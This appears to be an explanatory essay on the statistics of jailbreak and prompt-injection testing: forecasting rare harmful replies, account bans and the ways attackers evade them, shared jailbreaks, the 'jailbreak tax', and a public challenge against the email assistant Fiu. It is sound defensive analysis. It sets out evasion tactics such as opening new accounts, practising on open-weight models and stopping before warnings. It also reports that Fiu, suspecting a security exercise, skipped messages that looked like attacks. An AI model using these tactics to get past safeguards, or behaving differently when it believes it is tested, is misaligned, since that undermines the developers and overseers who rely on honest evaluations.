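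If the attempts are independent, the number of people who succeed in the first example will usually fall between 80 and 120. If all 10,000 people instead copy the same ten prompts from a website, and each prompt has one chance in 1,000 of working for everybody, there is about a 99% chance that nobody succeeds and a 1% chance that everybody does. The average is still about 100 people, but the developer could learn very little from a long period without a successful jailbreak.

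Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study how failures that a small test misses can appear once a model is in wide use. If n queries have chances p₁ to pₙ of producing a harmful reply, the probability of at least one harmful reply is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Suppose one query in 10,000 gets a harmful reply half the time and the rest never do. A test of 1,000 random queries has a 90% chance of including none of the dangerous ones. A service that receives 100,000 random queries has a 99% chance of giving at least one harmful reply.

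Jones and colleagues try to predict these failures by measuring each test query's chance of a harmful reply, even when that chance is tiny. They take the ten highest chances in the test and extend the trend to larger numbers of queries. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a chance of 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁶. The exponent's size has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. They assume it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, which gives about 10⁻³·⁴, or one in 2,400, for the most dangerous query in 100,000.

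When researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They tested Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. Most of the experiments measured how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is quicker than judging whole replies. The researchers also didn't adapt their queries to refusals, so the forecasts don't cover attackers who learn from them.

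### Detection and bans

Companies can make failed attempts risky for the attacker by closing accounts that send suspicious requests. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure ends the account with probability d. Call the chance of success before a ban S. The attacker succeeds at once with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) she fails but keeps her account, and is back where she began. So

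S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S,

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

The table uses p = 0.01, so a jailbreak takes 100 attempts on average if nobody closes the account.

| Chance that a failure ends the account (d) | Chance of success before a ban | Average number of accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.001 | 91% | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 17% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50.5 |

Two services could both report that a jailbreak takes 100 attempts, yet an attacker with one account would have a 91% chance of success on one and a 2% chance on the other.

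Bans do much less against a crowd of casual users, because most of them give up before a ban would have stopped them. In the opening example, p is 0.001 and each of the 10,000 people stops after ten attempts. With d = 0.05, bans would reduce the number who succeed from about 100 to about 80. For an attacker who never gives up, bans would reduce the chance of success from 100% to 2%, as long as she can't open another account.

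If she can open new accounts, a ban only slows her down. With d = 0.05 in the table, she needs about five extra accounts, so the protection depends on how hard each one is to get. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. During the main test, their hypothetical developer tells the red team when the service would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. It doesn't close their accounts, because that would leave less time to look for jailbreaks. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past identity checks and open a new account.

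The formula for S also assumes that d is the same after every failure. Clymer and colleagues describe a service that first suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, and bans her only if she continues. An attacker could make a few attempts on each account and stop before the warning. But a monitor that also detects successful jailbreaks could close the account before the attacker gets a second answer.

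Bans offer little protection against an attacker who practises elsewhere. She can develop her attack on an open-weight model on her own computer, where nobody sees the failures, and use only the finished version on the monitored service. If practice raises her p from 1% to 20%, her chance of succeeding before a ban rises from 17% to 83%. Practice doesn't always transfer this well, as Ehghaghi and colleagues found when they moved GCG strings from a small model to a larger one.

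Clymer and colleagues estimate risk by comparing the time needed to evade safeguards with the time the model's help would save an attacker and the time people with little expertise would be willing to spend. If evading the safeguards usually takes 50 hours, a model whose answers save 20 hours is of little use to a novice attacker, but she may still make the effort if the answers save 500. Some of these inputs come from surveys of experts, so the final estimate may be much less certain than the measured evasion time.

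### Sharing an attack or switching models

The calculations so far assume that each attacker works alone. But a universal jailbreak can be shared, so only one person has to find it. If she needs 1,000 attempts and 500 other people each succeed with it on their first attempt, the total is 1,500 attempts, or about 3 per person. An evaluator who reports 1,000 attempts has measured only the first attacker's effort.

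How many people benefit from a jailbreak depends on how long it keeps working. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer updates the model and its filters every 24 hours, using jailbreaks that monitors catch, that people post online or that researchers submit for a reward. The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

Suppose attackers find a new universal jailbreak every 20 days on average, at random times. If the developer fixes each one within a day, at least one will be working about 5% of the time. If each fix takes ten days, that rises to 39%, even though the jailbreaks are just as hard to find. The developer also can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about, and someone who keeps one private and uses it sparingly may escape notice for much longer.

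An attacker can also switch to another model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues that people refused by one model will probably try others, so the security of the whole group depends on the weakest models they can reach. FAR.AI's tests found a large gap between the cost of jailbreaking the strongest models and the weakest. If one model takes 1,000 attempts and another takes 10, raising the first to 10,000 barely affects an attacker who is willing to use either.

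But an attacker can switch to a less protected model only if it can do the same job. If only the better-protected model can carry out a particular cyberattack, jailbreaking the other one doesn't help with that attack. A high number of attempts therefore matters most for models with dangerous abilities that aren't available elsewhere.

### Is the output worth having?

A jailbroken model may comply and still give a wrong answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how often this happens without having to judge dangerous instructions. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, jailbroke the models, and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

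(normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy,

where the accuracy after the jailbreak excludes refusals.

Llama 3.1 70B normally answered 93.9% of school mathematics problems correctly. The PAIR jailbreak reduced that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%, and the largest reduction in the study was 92%. Some other attacks barely reduced accuracy, even when they got past the model's refusals about as often as the damaging ones. Attacks that need the same number of attempts can therefore give the attacker answers of very different quality.

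If a jailbreak reduces a model's accuracy by 91%, an attacker needs 11 times as many attempts to get each correct answer. The reduction may hinder her even more if she can't tell which answers are correct, since extra attempts would give her mostly wrong ones.

Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that larger models lost a smaller share of their accuracy when jailbroken, among Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reached a different conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them multiple-choice tests in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at maximum length, and it still did better on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did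 without a jailbreak. A 7.7% loss raises the number of attempts per correct answer by only about 8%.

The choice of attacks explains some of the difference between the two studies. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the 2026 study disguise the question in a cipher. Less capable models often fail to decode the question, so they have more to gain from becoming more capable. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite each question, which none of the 28 jailbreaks does. A more capable model can't recover information that a rewrite has removed, so attacks like PAIR could still have a high tax.

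Zhu and colleagues also found that most of the 28 attacks don't get past Anthropic's current filters, which makes the attacks' low tax less worrying. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that the UK AI Security Institute announced in 2026, was an exception. It got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the filter, depending on the model, and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning by only 2%. With so few prompts, even 25 out of 25 is consistent with a true rate as low as 89%. The result is still strong evidence that developers can't count on attacks becoming less useful as they get better at avoiding filters.

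Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. Across the five Claude models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary experiment where the model acted as an agent on a biology task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. All the main tests used harmless questions, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the losses would be similar on harmful ones.

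### What a long run of failures supports

When a test produces no successful jailbreaks, the rule of three gives a lower limit on the expected number of attempts needed for one. Kaur also asks how much such a result should change someone's mind about whether the model is safe.

Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful replies to 1% or 0.5% of prompts. She tests 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, and sees no harmful replies. The chance of this is 0.99^520 if the rate is 1% and 0.995^520 if it is 0.5%. The first chance is about 7% of the second, so she should now put the probability of the higher rate at about 7%. The table compares this with a model whose possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, and also shows what she should believe after exactly one harmful reply.

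| Possible rates | Probability of the higher rate before the test | After no harmful replies in 520 | After one harmful reply in 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 50% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 50% | 44% | 61% |

If none of the 520 prompts produces a jailbreak, that is strong evidence against a success rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.1%. The developer would need more than 5,000 prompts, all without a jailbreak, for equally strong evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

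Kaur concludes that at the 1% rate a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. The calculation is correct, but both results favour a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate. A 1% rate would produce about five harmful replies on average and a 0.5% rate about three, so a single harmful reply is more likely at 0.5%. A single failure counts against the model only when the higher of the two rates is below about 0.27%.

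The amount of evidence a developer needs depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the developer starts with even odds, Kaur calculates that the developer needs 915 clean prompts to rule out a 1% rate in favour of 0.5%. For rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, the number rises to about 92,000.

These numbers hold only if the prompts are independent. Suppose the 520 prompts come from 20 templates with 26 prompts each, and a template works either on all its prompts or on none. The test then contains only 20 independent trials. If the share of templates that work is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, a clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 47%, whereas 520 independent prompts would lower it to 7%. Real prompts probably fall between full independence and this complete dependence within templates.

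An evaluator can't tell from a clean result which case applies, because every prompt has the same outcome. The evaluator could run the same prompts on a weaker model and check whether the successes cluster in a few templates. Kaur gives an example of such clustering from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic drew five replies to each of 328 prompts and found harmful replies to four of them. One of the four got a harmful reply about half the time, so the 1,640 replies were clearly not independent trials.

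A test also has to give different results for safe and unsafe models. Kaur illustrates this with an expert campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%. If the same campaign would break a safe model 85% of the time, a failure lowers that probability only to 40%. If it would break both kinds equally often, a failure leaves the probability at 50%. To estimate these rates, a tester needs to run the campaign on models with known weaknesses, and Kaur says that laboratories almost never report such results.

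### Six thousand emails

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a 2026 public challenge in which anyone could email a prompt injection to Fiu, an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, to try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and nobody succeeded.

If every email were an independent attempt with the same chance of success, the rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05%, or fewer than one leak in 2,000 emails. But one person sent 20 variations in four minutes, and some of the emails were only congratulations. If each sender counted as one trial instead, the limit would be about 0.15% per person.

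The emails also affected one another. Fiu processed them in batches, and when the first few were obvious attacks, it became more suspicious of the rest. Irarrázaval later had Fiu start fresh with each email. At around the 500th email, Fiu noted in its memory that the messages were probably a security exercise. Irarrázaval's earlier post, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), written after the first 4,000 emails, reports that Fiu had started skipping messages that looked like attacks and that he had to restart it several times. An assistant that receives one malicious email among a hundred ordinary ones might be less careful.

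The rules made the task harder too. According to the contest website, hackmyclaw (2026), Fiu checked its email only every three hours and had instructions not to reply without its owner's approval. An attacker had to make it break that instruction as well as reveal the secret. Failed attempts got no reply, so attackers could learn almost nothing from them. Irarrázaval thinks an exchange of 20 emails would be more dangerous than 20 separate attempts.

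He didn't run the same challenge on a weaker model, so it is hard to know how much of the result was due to Opus 4.6 and how much to the rules. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded far more often in the graphical-interface test that VentureBeat reported. The 6,000 failed attempts are therefore evidence that this assistant resists one-off emails, but not that the model resists prompt injection in general.

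The software developer Simon Willison (2026) sees the result as a sign that companies' training has made these attacks much harder. He still advises against using an AI agent where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. Less sophisticated attackers might too, if there are enough of them. If one in 10,000 malicious emails caused a leak, 6,000 independent emails would have a 55% chance of causing none. At that rate, a million malicious emails sent to similar assistants would cause about 100 leaks.
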